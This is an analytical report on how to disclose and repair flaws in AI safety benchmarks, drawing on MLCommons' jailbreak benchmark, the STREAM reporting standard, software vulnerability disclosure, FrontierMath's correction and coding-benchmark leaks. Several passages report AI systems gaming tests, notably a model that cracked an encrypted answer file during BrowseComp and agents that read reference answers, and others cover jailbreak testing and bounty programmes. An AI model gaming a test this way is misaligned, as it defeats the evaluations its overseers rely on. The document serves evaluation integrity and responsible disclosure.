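MLCommons, an industry consortium that builds AI benchmarks, explains its release decisions in unusual detail. Its Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0 measures how well models resist jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get past a model's refusals. Maple and colleagues sent eight open-weight models 264 harmful requests, 24 in each of 11 hazard categories. When they rewrote the same requests using known jailbreaks, the share of unsafe answers rose from 11.08% to 18.65%.

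Maple and colleagues treated every release as irreversible and judged it by the worst harm it could realistically cause, not by the harm they would expect in a typical case. For each hazard category they considered:

- how severe the harm could be, and on what scale
- whether anyone could reverse it
- whether the content has a lawful use
- whether attackers mainly lack information or mainly lack materials
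- how sophisticated the likely attackers are

They also distinguish between publishing that a weakness exists and publishing something that makes it much easier to exploit.

| Material | Public | Kept for authorised reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| Results | Each model's overall grade and its change under attack, plus results by hazard and by type of attack for all models combined | Each model's results by hazard and by type of attack |
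| Attacks | A classification of attack types | The specific attacks, the rewritten prompts and the code |
| Scorer | Its stages, marking rules and error rates | The models and prompts it uses, and its decision thresholds |
| Records | A description of the method | Every prompt and response, with the human and automated marks |

The earlier version 0.5 was more secretive. MLCommons anonymised all of its results, whereas version 1.0 names the models.

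The limit on published detail is strictest for indiscriminate weapons. Their worst outcomes are catastrophic and hard to contain, and the need for specialised knowledge is one of the main barriers to causing them. Maple and colleagues therefore expect never to publish more detail on this hazard than results for all models combined. In version 1.0, the models gave unsafe answers to 3.65% of the plain weapons requests and 17.85% of those rewritten as jailbreaks. Readers can see that jailbreaks work on this subject without learning which model is easiest to break.

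Child sexual exploitation received equal scrutiny because it is the only category whose content has no lawful purpose. Maple and colleagues expect to publish results for each model in future versions, because child-safety experts advised that these would be valuable to organisations that respond to this kind of abuse. The severity of the hazard did not by itself determine how much detail to release, because an identifiable group of defenders could use that detail.

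MLCommons adopted a member organisation's suggestion to publish a model's results for a single category only with margins of error, because results this sensitive must be accurate. Version 1.0 can't meet that condition, so for now MLCommons withholds those results for every category.

Each model received only 24 plain requests per category, so one unsafe answer changes its unsafe-answer rate by about four percentage points. If a model gave one unsafe answer out of 24, the 95% confidence interval for that rate would run from roughly 1% to 20%, even if the scorer made no mistakes.

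On responses that people had labelled, the scorer passed 16.4% of the unsafe ones and flagged 37.9% of the safe ones. Maple and colleagues say these rates are above their target. The scorer gives only a yes-or-no judgement, with no measure of confidence, so a margin of error based on sample size would not account for the scorer's own mistakes.

Readers can find a further problem only because the error rates were published. If the scorer flagged 37.9% of safe responses throughout the benchmark, it would report at least 37.9% of all responses as unsafe, even if every one was safe. It reported only 18.65% as unsafe under attack, so its error rates must have been different on the benchmark's own responses, perhaps because the human-marked set was harder. Readers therefore can't use the published rates to correct the benchmark's scores.

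Maple and colleagues also disclosed a flaw in their own work without giving away the protected material. They discovered after running the tests that one of the tested models, Qwen 2.5 7B, had helped generate the prompts for one of the attacks. This may have made the model look more vulnerable than it is. They name the model but not the attack, and they give a limit on the error. If *R* is the model's unsafe rate over all 11 attacks, leaving out the affected attack could lower it by at most:

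(1 − *R*) / 10

For a model with an unsafe rate of 30%, that would be seven points. Maple and colleagues conclude that the change would not affect Qwen's grade. A team that finds a flaw in its capability benchmark could publish a similar limit the same day, well before corrected scores are ready.

### Which of those reasons carry over

The MLCommons benchmark measures whether a model refuses harmful requests under pressure, while a dangerous-capability benchmark measures what the model can do, so leaks from the two would cause different harms. Anyone with a working jailbreak prompt can use it on models that people have already downloaded. A leaked exploitability label affects only a model's score and does not help anyone get harmful output from the model.

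The misuse argument is therefore much weaker for labels, but the gaming argument applies in full. MLCommons withholds its prompts partly because developers could train models to recognise them without making the models more robust. A developer could do the same with a private set of biology questions.

The limit on weapons results doesn't work well here. Under that rule, Reflection could not have published Beam's 62.4% score on chemistry, and outsiders would have had much less evidence for judging Reflection's decision to release the model. A high knowledge score might help an attacker choose between models, but it doesn't show that the model will comply with harmful requests.

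The rule about margins of error applies well here because corrected scores come from fewer items. In *Deep Ignorance*, the two filters swapped ranks on the robust subset, but their scores differed by less than one point, and each score has a sampling margin of about three points either way. Publishing the new ranking without these margins would replace one misleading result with another.

MLCommons applied the test of worst realistic harm to releasing details. For a dangerous-capability benchmark, researchers should also apply it to withholding them, since an uncorrected score could, at worst, lead to the release of a dangerous open-weight model.

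### The minimum a reader needs

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) is a standard for reporting chemical and biological benchmarks in the documents that developers publish with new models. It focuses on what readers of those documents need to know. McCaslin and colleagues consulted 23 experts from government, companies, universities and civil society. The standard has 28 criteria in six groups: the threat that a test addresses, how its makers built and scored it, how evaluators prompted the model, the results, a comparison such as human performance, and the conclusions.

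For each criterion, a report earns one point for full compliance, half a point for meeting a stated minimum, and nothing otherwise. The points measure only the quality of the reporting, so a developer could score well with a poor test if readers had enough information to see that it was poor.

Several criteria apply directly to flawed items. A developer must give the number of questions used and, for full credit, explain how it chose them if it left some out. It must also say who wrote the answer key and, for full credit, describe any checks and what happened to ambiguous questions. In one example of a good answer, experts disagree about five questions and the evaluators throw them out. The report gives the number of questions removed without identifying them, and a team could report exploitable items in the same way.

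All of this must appear in the developer's own report. To earn full credit, a developer that used WMDP-Bio Robust would have to state that it used 868 of 1,273 questions and explain what happened to the rest, rather than just cite *Deep Ignorance*.

STREAM has no criterion for choice-only accuracy, although McCaslin and colleagues acknowledge that multiple-choice options can contain cues to the right answer. A developer could report this accuracy under the criterion for alternative testing conditions. A separate criterion would make it much harder to overlook, and reporting it would reveal no questions or answers.

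STREAM and MLCommons conflict over how much to disclose when a model marks the answers. A developer that follows STREAM must name the scoring model and, for full credit, publish a sample of its instructions. MLCommons withholds both, because developers could tune their own models to get higher marks from the scoring model. An exception in STREAM could reconcile the two approaches. A developer loses no credit for omitting sensitive details if it gives them to an independent body, which then makes a public statement about them.

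McCaslin and colleagues give examples of details that could be hazardous: how to acquire a weapon, how to complete a critical step in an attack, and little-known facts about specific pathogens. Neither a count of exploitable items nor a description of the flaw contains any of these.

### One example from a private test

STREAM also has a criterion for publishing a sample question and answer from every test. The developer may black out the dangerous parts, as long as readers can still see how complex the task is. For full credit, the developer must also say whether the example is typical. McCaslin and colleagues illustrate this with a question about modifying a pathogen. They hide the pathogen, the genetic change and the laboratory steps, but give the approximate length of the hidden text and the question's difficulty relative to the others.

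*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) found no such example in the reports for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 or Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. It compared the three reports with the standard. Of 23 criteria, eight were met in full by at least one report, another eight were met only in part, and the remaining seven were not met by any report.

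Coverage varied a lot, even within one report. The o3 report at least partly met 11 of 20 applicable criteria for one test but only 8 of 22 for another. The Gemini report never met more than 5 of 19. All three reports came out before STREAM did, so the developers could not have followed it. Reed, McCaslin and Righetti helped write STREAM, though they sent their assessments to the companies for comment before finalising them.

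Claude Opus 4's report gives results for 33 private questions about biological weapons. According to Reed and colleagues, readers can't tell whether the questions require factual recall or planning, or how detailed the answers have to be. Publishing one partly redacted question could clarify much of this.

Reed and colleagues argue that if later models train on the example, one question carries far less risk to the developer than a whole test would. On a 33-question test, the question would be worth three points out of 100, and the developer could drop it from future scoring.

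An example question is limited evidence of a benchmark's quality, because the developer chooses it and the other 32 may not be as good. Researchers reporting a flaw can invent a harmless question to illustrate it, but that doesn't show that the real test has the flaw. A question that the maintainer has already retired is better evidence, and publishing it does very little harm.

Other missing details, such as a test's format, carry no comparable risk. OpenAI reported that o3 and an earlier model, o1, both scored 59% on a virology test in which they chose one answer per question. SecureBio, which designed the test, later ran both models in its recommended format, where a model must find every correct option. o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. The easier format may have hidden o3's improvement. A reader who knew that OpenAI's format differed from the recommended one could have suspected this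 without seeing any of the questions.

### What the law adds

STREAM is voluntary, but some developers have legal duties to report on their evaluations. California's SB 53, a 2025 law, applies to developers of frontier models, the most advanced general-purpose systems. According to the Legislature's September 2025 analysis of the bill, developers must disclose in a transparency report whether third parties took part in their risk assessments and whether the model reached any of the stated risk thresholds. Developers that meet only the law's computing threshold publish a less detailed summary.

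Developers may redact what they publish for reasons that include protecting their trade secrets and complying with other laws. Martinez (2025) points out that this permission covers only published documents. Developers often license evaluation material from other companies under confidentiality agreements, and she warns that they may struggle to honour those agreements while complying with the law. A private benchmark from an outside supplier could raise this problem.

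According to an analysis by the California State Assembly, SB 53 does not require developers to publish risk assessments for models they use only internally. Developers instead send summaries of these assessments to the state's Office of Emergency Services, which keeps them confidential.

In the European Union, developers can sign a Code of Practice to show that they comply with the AI Act. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*, signatories keep detailed documentation on each model for at least ten years and give it to the AI Office and to downstream users on request. The Code exempts free, open-source models that pose no systemic risk. The European Commission says a separate chapter on safety and security applies only to the few companies with the most advanced models.

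The California duties concern a developer's conclusions, so a developer could meet them without publishing any test questions or labels. A flaw would still matter if correcting it changed the conclusion about whether a model had reached a threshold. Neither SB 53 nor the Code governs an independent researcher who finds a flaw in someone else's test, so that researcher has little legal guidance on what to publish.

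### A worked decision

In an invented example, a biology test has 500 four-option questions. The questions are public, but the maintainer keeps the answer key private and marks the answers developers submit. A research team works with the maintainer to run a choice-only test on three models that anyone can download. All three models choose the same option on 160 questions. That option is right on 120 of these, which the team labels exploitable, and wrong on the other 40.

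Two developers have already quoted scores from the test in safety reports. The maintainer still has their models' answers and marks them again.

| Questions scored | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| All 500 | 72.2% | 71.2% |
| The 380 left without the exploitable questions | 65.0% | 70.0% |
| The 340 left without any question on which the three models agreed | 67.6% | 72.1% |

The team should immediately publish the number of exploitable questions and the corrected scores on the 380 questions. Model B looked slightly less capable than Model A but may be more capable. Each corrected score has a sampling margin of nearly five points, so the team should also publish the margins and avoid claiming that the order has definitely reversed.

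It should also describe the flaw. If a cue in the wording gave away all 120 answers, someone who knew no biology could score about 43% by following the cue and guessing the rest, compared with 25% from guessing alone. But that person could already score about 41% by running the same three models, submitting the answers they agree on and guessing the rest. The description adds little for a determined cheat, and it shows other evaluators what to look for. The team can illustrate the flaw with an invented question about baking.

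The team should withhold the labels. An outsider who reran the three models could use them to confirm 120 answers, nearly a quarter of the key. Honest readers would gain much less. They could inspect the flagged questions for cues, but they couldn't recompute anyone's score without the key. For the same reason, the team should withhold a working exploit, which here would be a sheet of 120 correct answers.

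The maintainer can still release a corrected test without revealing any of the answer key. To do this, the maintainer should drop all 160 questions on which the models agreed. Anyone can work out that list by running the models, so publishing it reveals nothing new. If the maintainer dropped only the 120 exploitable questions, outsiders would learn that the shared choice was wrong on the other 40, and those questions would still count. Dropping all 160 does remove 40 questions that may be sound. Both models found these harder than average, so removing them raises the models' scores by two or three points, and the new scores are not directly comparable with those on the 380.

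The decision about labels depends on the answer key being private. If the key were public, the team would have no answers to protect and should publish every label at once.

A more dangerous subject would not change the decision in the same way, because the labels contain no biology. The subject would matter if the questions came from real laboratory protocols, because readers could then use the labels to identify the reliable protocols. In that case the team should keep the labels private, even if the answer key is public, and publish only the number of flawed questions, the type of flaw and the corrected scores.

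## Telling maintainers and releasing a corrected benchmark

In the invented example, one maintainer held the answer key, marked every submission and still had both developers' answers. Someone who finds a flaw in a real benchmark may not know who maintains it, how many copies exist or which companies have relied on its scores.

Software security has a long-established procedure for getting flaws fixed. The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, has handled reports of software flaws since 1988, and *The CERT Guide to Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* (Householder, Wassermann and colleagues, 2017) describes its approach. *The CERT Guide to CVD in a Nutshell*, also from CERT/CC, summarises the guide's online edition in six phases, adapted from the international standard ISO/IEC 30111. The last column of the table applies those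 phases to a benchmark.

| Phase | Software | Benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Discovery | A researcher finds a vulnerability | A researcher finds that models can pass items without the capability |
| Reporting | The researcher tells the vendor or a coordinator | The researcher tells the maintainer |
| Validation | The vendor checks the report and decides how urgent it is | The maintainer repeats the audit and estimates the effect on scores |
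| Remediation | The vendor writes and tests a patch | The maintainer repairs the items or the scorer, then audits the result |
| Public awareness | The vendor and the researcher publish an advisory | They publish a new version, a list of changes and corrected scores |
| Deployment | Customers install the patch | Developers rescore their models and correct their safety reports |

### Confirming the flaw and finding who is affected

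Before reporting a flaw, the finder should repeat the audit, preferably with different models. The finder should also ask someone who knows the subject to read a sample of the flagged items, because a choice-only test can flag sound ones, and estimate how much the flaw changes published scores, because that determines how urgent the report is.

CERT/CC warns that some reports are too vague for vendors to reproduce the problem. A useful report on a benchmark would include the flagged items, the prompts, the exact model versions and the code. Researchers can send all of this to the maintainer privately, even if they publish only totals.

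The finder also needs a list of people who use the test. For WMDP, the list would start with the Center for AI Safety, which led the project, and Inspect Evals and Stanford AIMS Lab, which redistribute its questions. It would then include companies that quote a WMDP score in a safety report, such as Reflection, and anyone who relied on those reports to make a decision.

### Giving notice and agreeing an embargo

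The finder should write to the maintainer privately and propose a publication date. Anyone can read an issue on a public code-hosting site, so the maintainer needs another way to receive sensitive reports. OpenSSF's *Guide to implementing a coordinated vulnerability disclosure process for open source projects* advises projects to set up a channel for reports, a private place to develop patches, and an embargo list. Many benchmarks are open-source projects, so their maintainers could do the same.

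According to PortSwigger's *Best practice playbook expanded to include clear comms, safe harbor clauses*, much of the security community allows 90 days before publication, but FIRST, an association of incident-response teams, recommends no fixed period. A fixed period would work badly for benchmarks, because a maintainer can delete items in an afternoon but might need months to find experts who can write new ones.

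Long embargoes are also harder to keep. CERT/CC observes that a leak becomes more likely as the embargo gets longer and involves more parties. If each of *n* parties independently has a chance *q* of leaking in any month, the chance of a leak within *t* months is:

1 − (1 − *q*)^(*nt*)

If each party has a 1% chance of leaking each month, the chance of a leak over three months is 9% with three parties and 45% with twenty.

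Software researchers sometimes warn a vendor's customers, as well as the vendor, before publishing a flaw. The equivalent group for a benchmark is the developers who run it, but one of them might use the details to change a score. The maintainer can instead ask every developer for its models' saved answers, without revealing which items are under review, and mark them itself.

CERT/CC also warns that telling the public about a flaw without offering a remedy can help attackers. But disclosing a benchmark flaw is already a partial remedy, because readers can immediately give the score less weight. An embargo on a benchmark flaw should therefore cover the details but not the flaw's existence. It should end early if someone starts to exploit the flaw, as in software, or if a developer is about to release a model based on the flawed score.

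### Where the software procedure fails

A benchmark may have no active maintainer. Jacovi, Caciularu and colleagues (2023), in *Stop Uploading Test Data in Plain Text*, note that leaderboards with hidden answers are expensive to run and that their hosts tend to discontinue them. If a host shuts down such a test without releasing the answer key, nobody else can rescore old results.

CERT/CC advises finders to assume that people who stop replying are busy, and to keep trying. If a deadline passes without an answer, the finder can publish a corrected version independently, as *Deep Ignorance* did with WMDP-Bio Robust. The corrected version needs a distinctive name, a version number and an item count, because two different sets are already called WMDP-Bio Robust.

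Copies of a benchmark also make it hard to correct. CERT/CC's *Troubleshooting Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* lists a similar problem in software, where a flaw can affect unknown downstream vendors, meaning companies that have built the faulty component into their own products. A research group may have copied a benchmark's questions into its own test suite years ago, and the maintainer has no way of knowing this or of sending the group an update.

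The hardest part is getting developers to correct their safety reports after publication. CERT/CC treats deploying a fix as a separate activity from disclosing the flaw, which works for software because customers want to protect their own computers. A developer has less reason to correct a safety report, particularly if the new score makes its model look more dangerous. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) note that legal scholars have warned that a developer may avoid documenting a risk because the record could later help someone prove negligence. They suggest that this could explain why companies ignore reports of jailbreaks. It could equally lead a company to ignore news that one of its scores was too low.

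The finder should directly tell both the company that reported the score and anyone who relied on it, such as a regulator. The company should add a dated correction to its original report, so that anyone who finds the old score also finds the new one.

### Four ways to repair a benchmark

A maintainer can delete the faulty items, rewrite them, replace them with items from a held-out set, or change the scorer. The table applies when the questions are public and a reader has both the original and corrected versions.

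| Repair | What a reader can learn | What happens to old scores |
|---|---|---|
| Delete the faulty items | Which items were faulty | Anyone with the models' answers and the key can recompute them |
| Rewrite the faulty items | Which items were faulty, and often what gave the answers away | Models must answer the rewritten items |
| Replace only the faulty items | Which items were faulty | Models must answer the new items |
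| Replace the whole set | Only that the maintainer issued a new test | They no longer compare directly with new scores |
| Change the scorer | The type of flaw, if the code is public | The maintainer can usually re-mark saved responses |

Deleting the faulty items is the easiest repair, and it suits a test like WMDP whose answers are already public. A reader can compare the two versions to see which items were labeled faulty, but this reveals no answers. The shorter test is less precise. At a score of 50%, the sampling margin is about 2.7 percentage points either way on 1,273 items and 3.3 on 868. Deletion can also shift the balance of topics if most of the faulty items covered the same subject.

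Rewriting questions keeps the benchmark's length and range of topics, but it can expose a private answer key. If the right option stands out because it is longer than the others, the maintainer should reword all four options. If only the three wrong options are lengthened, anyone who compares the versions can see which one stayed the same. The new wording may also contain a new cue, so the maintainer needs to repeat the choice-only test. BenchJack re-audited its patched agent benchmarks and found new exploits in most of them.

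A held-out set can supply replacements if it is large enough and safe to publish. WMDP's 122 held-out biology questions are too few to replace 405 exploitable ones and too sensitive to release. They may also contain the same cues.

A change to the scorer, like Reflection's correction for stray symbols, applies to every item, so the maintainer doesn't have to identify any faulty questions. If models' responses are public, a reader can mark them with both versions of the scorer and see which items' scores changed. Some scorer repairs also require new runs, because an agent that read the reference answers during a test may have done no real work to re-mark.

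### Replacing every item

If the maintainer replaces every question, readers can't tell which of the old ones were faulty by comparing the two versions. But the old and new scores then come from different tests, so a change in score could reflect the model or the questions.

The maintainer could try to link the two versions by running the same models on both. Exploitable items make this difficult because they help weak models more. The table compares the earlier hypothetical benchmark, in which 30 of the 100 items were exploitable, with a new test that has no exploitable items but is otherwise equally difficult:

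| Model | Old test | New test | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers half of the sound items correctly | 65% | 50% | 15 points |
| Knows nothing | 47.5% | 25% | 22.5 points |

If the maintainer subtracted the average fall of 19 points from every old score, the first model would look nearly four points worse than it is, and the second nearly four points better. Running several models on both tests and publishing each pair of scores is more accurate. If an older model is no longer available, its score can't be converted reliably.

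As a compromise, a maintainer could replace some sound questions along with the faulty ones. Suppose experts have flagged 120 questions on a 500-question test with a private answer key. The maintainer could replace those 120 and half of the 380 sound questions. Only 39% of the 310 replaced questions would be faulty, so a reader couldn't tell which they were. The 190 questions kept would allow some comparison with old scores, but with a margin of error of about seven points either way, compared with five if the maintainer had kept all 380.

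That is a lot to give up for secrecy. It makes sense when labels would reveal part of a private answer key, but if the test's answers are already public, the maintainer might as well delete the faulty items and preserve the comparison.

### FrontierMath's second version

In June 2026, Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, released a large correction to FrontierMath, its benchmark of very difficult and mostly private mathematics problems. FrontierMath doesn't test for dangerous capabilities, and Epoch was correcting errors rather than shortcuts, but a maintainer could handle exploitable items in the same way.

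Epoch AI warned readers about errors in its benchmark a month before the repair was ready. In a notice dated 11 May, *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reported that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. Epoch said it believed most of the flags were valid and promised updated scores after people had checked them. The notice gave the type of defect and its rough extent but didn't identify the affected problems.

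Version 2 followed on 12 June. According to the changelog in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*, Epoch AI corrected 135 problems and removed 12. That is 42% of the original 350, more than the one-third given in the May notice, perhaps because the final count includes less serious errors. The changelog links to version 1, and the names of the new pages include "v2", so a careful reader can tell which version a score belongs to.

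The version matters because removing broken problems can by itself raise a score. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, the update cut seven problems from the hardest tier and left 43. If a model had solved 20 of the original 50 problems, and all 20 were sound, its score would rise from 40% to 46.5% without it solving anything new. Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, a short summary of Epoch's announcements, says scores rose across the board while the rankings stayed broadly similar. It also says Epoch rescored only a selection of notable models, so some older models may have only a version 1 score.

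Other sites republish these numbers. An archived data file for Our World in Data's *Share of FrontierMath problems solved correctly by AI models* (2026) was last updated the day before version 2 appeared. It describes Tiers 1–3 as 300 problems, but the new version has 295. Anyone who compared a score from that file with a current one from Epoch would be comparing results from two different versions of the benchmark.

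Because the problems are private, Epoch could publish exact counts without revealing which problems were faulty. However, Epoch discloses that OpenAI funded the benchmark and has exclusive access to part of it. If OpenAI also received the corrected problems, it could compare the two versions of its part to find the faulty ones. A dangerous-capability benchmark would need stricter separation from developers, because a developer with that access could learn which items were faulty in a test of its own models.

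### Fixes that come from users

Developers that run a benchmark can also repair it. In its *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026), Poolside tested two coding models on SWE-bench Verified, SWE-bench Multilingual, SWE-Bench Pro and Terminal-Bench 2.0, and found that the official versions of all four were open to cheating to some degree. In some cases the test files included later versions of the software, which contained the solutions, and in others a model could find solutions on the web.

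Poolside says it removed the leaked history from every affected benchmark and sent its fixes to the official projects. Its detailed list of changes includes this fix for only two of the four affected benchmarks, SWE-bench Multilingual and SWE-Bench Pro. Removing the history doesn't stop models from finding solutions on the web, so Poolside also built a tool that looks for both kinds of cheating. Poolside ran the tool on all of its evaluation runs, reviewed results by hand, and found no significant cheating.

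Poolside used issues and pull requests, which are proposed changes to a project's code. The report mentions no private notice or embargo. On a public project, everyone can see issues and pull requests as soon as they appear, so this was full disclosure that included a fix. That seems reasonable for a known type of leak in a test of coding skill. The maintainers received code they could use, and other developers could apply it without waiting.

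Until the official projects adopt the changes, however, Poolside's scores come from a private version of each test. Poolside took most of its competitors' scores from the competitors' announcements, and those companies may have used the unpatched versions. On SWE-bench Verified, the smaller Laguna model scored 69.9%, just ahead of a Qwen3.5 model at 69.2%. Closing a leak would tend to lower scores, but Poolside also fixed broken tasks and gave Terminal-Bench tasks generous computing resources, which would tend to raise them. A gap of 0.7 points is therefore very weak evidence that the Laguna model is better.

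A developer that repairs its own copy of a dangerous-capability benchmark might improve the test, or might find reasons to remove the items on which its model looks most dangerous. It should report scores on both the official and repaired versions, and send the changes to the maintainer so that every developer uses the same test.

### Keeping the new items out of training data

New items are useful only until models are trained on the answers. Many benchmark makers put a canary string, a long random sequence of characters, in every file. Developers can search their training data for the string and discard any document that contains it. If a model can later reproduce the string, it was probably trained on some of those files. The string only helps if developers look for it, and it doesn't protect copies of the questions that leave it out.

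Jacovi and colleagues recommend encrypting test files and publishing the key beside them. The key can be public because the encryption is only meant to stop automatic crawlers from collecting readable text. A password-protected archive is enough, but ordinary compression isn't, because some crawlers unpack compressed files. They also suggest a licence that forbids adapted versions, to discourage people from reposting the questions unencrypted, and ask dataset sites not to display test items in their online previews.

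The same advice applies to reports about flaws. Jacovi and colleagues count example questions printed in papers as exposed test data. They assume that a company may train on anything sent to its models, unless it guarantees that it won't. A researcher who audits a private test through a company's online service could therefore expose the whole test to future training. Jacovi and colleagues advise anyone who does this by accident to tell the public and the people who made the test data.

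They explicitly assumed that everyone involved wanted clean test data, and they wrote before AI agents could routinely search the web during a test. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 saw through an AI test, cracked the encryption* reports that a model taking the BrowseComp test recovered its encrypted answers using a publicly available password. Encryption with a public key still protects answers from simple crawlers, but it no longer safely hides them from the model under test. To hide them from the model, the maintainer has to keep the key private or cut off access to the files.

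Even a properly private set has limits. Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato (2026), in *Benchmark Contamination*, classify contamination by the defence that fails to stop it:

| Type | What reaches the model | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | The test item | A training set includes the quiz |
| Derivative | The source behind the item | A new question comes from a paper that the model has read |
| Temporal | The outcome of an event | The model "predicts" a discovery that it has read about |
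| Distributional | The general pattern | A new puzzle follows a very familiar template |
| Acquired | The answer, during the test | An agent finds it online |

Keeping questions private prevents only direct contamination, which is a serious limit for a replacement set of biology questions. Many WMDP questions came from open-access papers, and new questions from the same papers would test models on text they have probably read. This might not matter if the benchmark is meant to measure factual knowledge, but it would if the benchmark is meant to require reasoning.

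Acquired contamination also depends on what a model does in a particular run, so the maintainer can't certify in advance that a corrected benchmark is free of it. Angulo and colleagues propose attaching a short form to each score. The form records, among other things, which kinds of contamination the evaluators controlled, and it allows "unknown" as an answer. They had two outside coders check 41 documents for this kind of information, and none of the documents addressed all five types of contamination. The coders often disagreed about when a category applied, so the form may need clearer definitions before different evaluators can use it consistently.

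### Where to send a report

The maintainer is the natural recipient of a report about a benchmark's weakness, and some maintainers invite corrections. When Epoch AI introduced FrontierMath, it planned to expand its "error-bounties", or rewards for finding mistakes. But the person reporting a weakness may need outside help if the maintainer doesn't reply or if several organisations have to act together. CERT/CC lists disputes and cases involving many parties among the reasons to bring in a coordinator.

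The existing channels for reporting AI flaws mostly handle problems with models rather than with tests. The last column below is inferred from each channel's stated scope.

| Channel | What it handles | Would it take a benchmark flaw? |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark maintainer | Mistakes in its own test | Yes, if someone is still in charge |
| OpenAI's and Anthropic's weapons-related bounties | Jailbreaks, from researchers the company has accepted | Probably not |
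| Anthropic's cyber programme | Jailbreaks of Claude Fable 5, from anyone | Probably not |
| CERT/CC | Software vulnerabilities | Only if the flaw is also a security hole |
| Proposed capability clearinghouse | Evidence that a model has a dangerous capability | Only if the correction provides such evidence |

Barton-Cooper and Gleave criticise the weapons-related bounties because researchers must sign confidentiality agreements and can't see how the company will grade their findings. They say participants in Anthropic's programme can't discuss even resolved vulnerabilities without the company's consent. Those terms would be especially unsuitable for a benchmark flaw, which affects every developer that uses the test, because a researcher who submitted one through a bounty might lose the right to warn the other developers.

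Anthropic's cyber programme has better terms. Anyone can submit a jailbreak without a confidentiality agreement, tell other affected companies, and publish after coordinating the timing with Anthropic. Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI exclude jailbreaks from their disclosure programmes. Barton-Cooper says he emailed SpaceXAI in October 2025 about a jailbreak that produced instructions for a chemical weapon and received only an automated reply. He and Gleave write as frustrated users of the system, since both find and report such flaws, but the terms they describe would be a problem for any outside researcher.

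CERT/CC could help with some agent benchmarks. It defines a vulnerability as something that allows a breach of a security policy, which would cover a scorer that lets a tested model run code on the evaluator's machine. That definition probably wouldn't cover a multiple-choice question with an obvious right answer. In July 2026, researchers from several US universities released FLARE-AI, an open-source tool that sends reports of AI flaws into CERT/CC's process. Barton-Cooper and Gleave describe it as early-stage and dependent on companies choosing to take part.

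In *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities*, O'Brien (not the lead author of *Deep Ignorance*), Ee and colleagues (2024) propose a clearinghouse within the US government for reports of dangerous AI capabilities. Developers and outside researchers would send it evidence that a model could, for example, help a non-expert make a biological weapon. The clearinghouse would pass important reports to the agencies and companies best placed to respond, giving them time to prepare before the news became public.

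The proposal assumes that evaluation methods exist and will improve, and it explicitly leaves that work to others. It therefore would not cover a report that 405 biology questions are exploitable, but it would probably cover a report that a corrected score puts a model above a danger threshold, because the correction is evidence about the model.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave want an independent organisation to receive jailbreak reports, grade them, notify every affected company at once and publish statistics after an embargo. Such an organisation could handle benchmark flaws too, if its rules covered them, but it would need to notify the benchmark's maintainer first and then everyone who has relied on a score.

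## Letting outsiders check a claim without publishing the evidence

Suppose a research team reports that a third of the items in a private biology test are exploitable, but won't say which ones. Readers can't tell whether the team flagged sound items by mistake, or chose which items to drop after seeing how each choice changed the models' scores. Publishing the labels would let people investigate both possibilities, but if the answer key is private, it would also reveal answers. The team can support its claim in other ways, some of which provide much stronger evidence than others.

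### The DNA-screening precedent

The team could show the evidence to a few vetted people. The closest precedent comes from companies that make DNA to order, which screen each order for sequences that could help someone produce a dangerous pathogen or toxin. *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues, 2025) found, using only computer tests, that AI design tools could alter proteins of concern so that screening software missed them. Publishing the full data would have helped other researchers check the result, but it would also have shown people how to evade the screening.

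Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, co-wrote the study and describes the team's approach in the company's *When AI Meets Biology*. The team worked in confidence for ten months with partners, including DNA companies and biosecurity organisations, and published only after the companies had widely adopted patches. It also asked government agencies and policy experts how much to release. Some wanted everything published so that others could reproduce the work, and some wanted to withhold anything that might help an attacker.

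The team settled on controlled access, run by the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a non-profit:

1. A researcher applies to IBBIS, giving their identity, affiliation and intended use.
2. A committee of biosecurity experts decides whether the applicant is a legitimate scientist doing relevant work.
3. An approved applicant signs an agreement that includes non-disclosure terms.
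4. IBBIS then provides the data or code. It sorts the material into tiers by hazard, from low-risk summaries up to the most sensitive software.

The scheme also has rules for declassifying material once the risk has fallen and for handing everything to another organisation if IBBIS can't continue. Microsoft gave IBBIS an endowment to fund the work permanently. The journal *Science* accepted the arrangement. Microsoft believes this is the first time a leading journal has formally endorsed tiered access for an information hazard.

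A benchmark's owner could copy most of this. The public report would give the number of exploitable items and the type of flaw, and vetted researchers could get the labels and the items. MLCommons already reserves its prompts and marks for authorised reviewers. A reviewer could then repeat the audit, check whether any flagged items are sound, and say publicly whether the total is right. Everyone else has to trust the reviewer, and they learn nothing if nobody applies or if the access agreement stops a critic from speaking.

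The vetting can be lighter than for the DNA study, because leaked labels could only distort a test's scores.

### How much vetting is enough

Carter and Butchello (2026), in *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools*, suggest how to match the vetting to the risk. They wrote the report for the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a security non-profit, after interviewing people who build, fund or host such tools. They sort tools into four levels of risk and set looser rules for people who use a tool through a hosted service than for people who download it, because the host can monitor its use.

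| Risk level | Who may download the full tool | Who may use it through a hosted service |
|---|---|---|
| 1, very low | Anyone | Anyone |
| 2, low | People with a confirmed identity and affiliation | Anyone |
| 3, medium | The same people, if they also have a reason to use it | People with a confirmed identity and affiliation |
| 4, high | The same people, if a specific project requires it | The same people, if they also have a reason to use it |

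At level 2, a host might check an applicant's email address and their institution's website. At level 3, it might also hold a video call and look up the applicant's publications. At level 4, it might ask for grant documents and contact a colleague who knows about the project.

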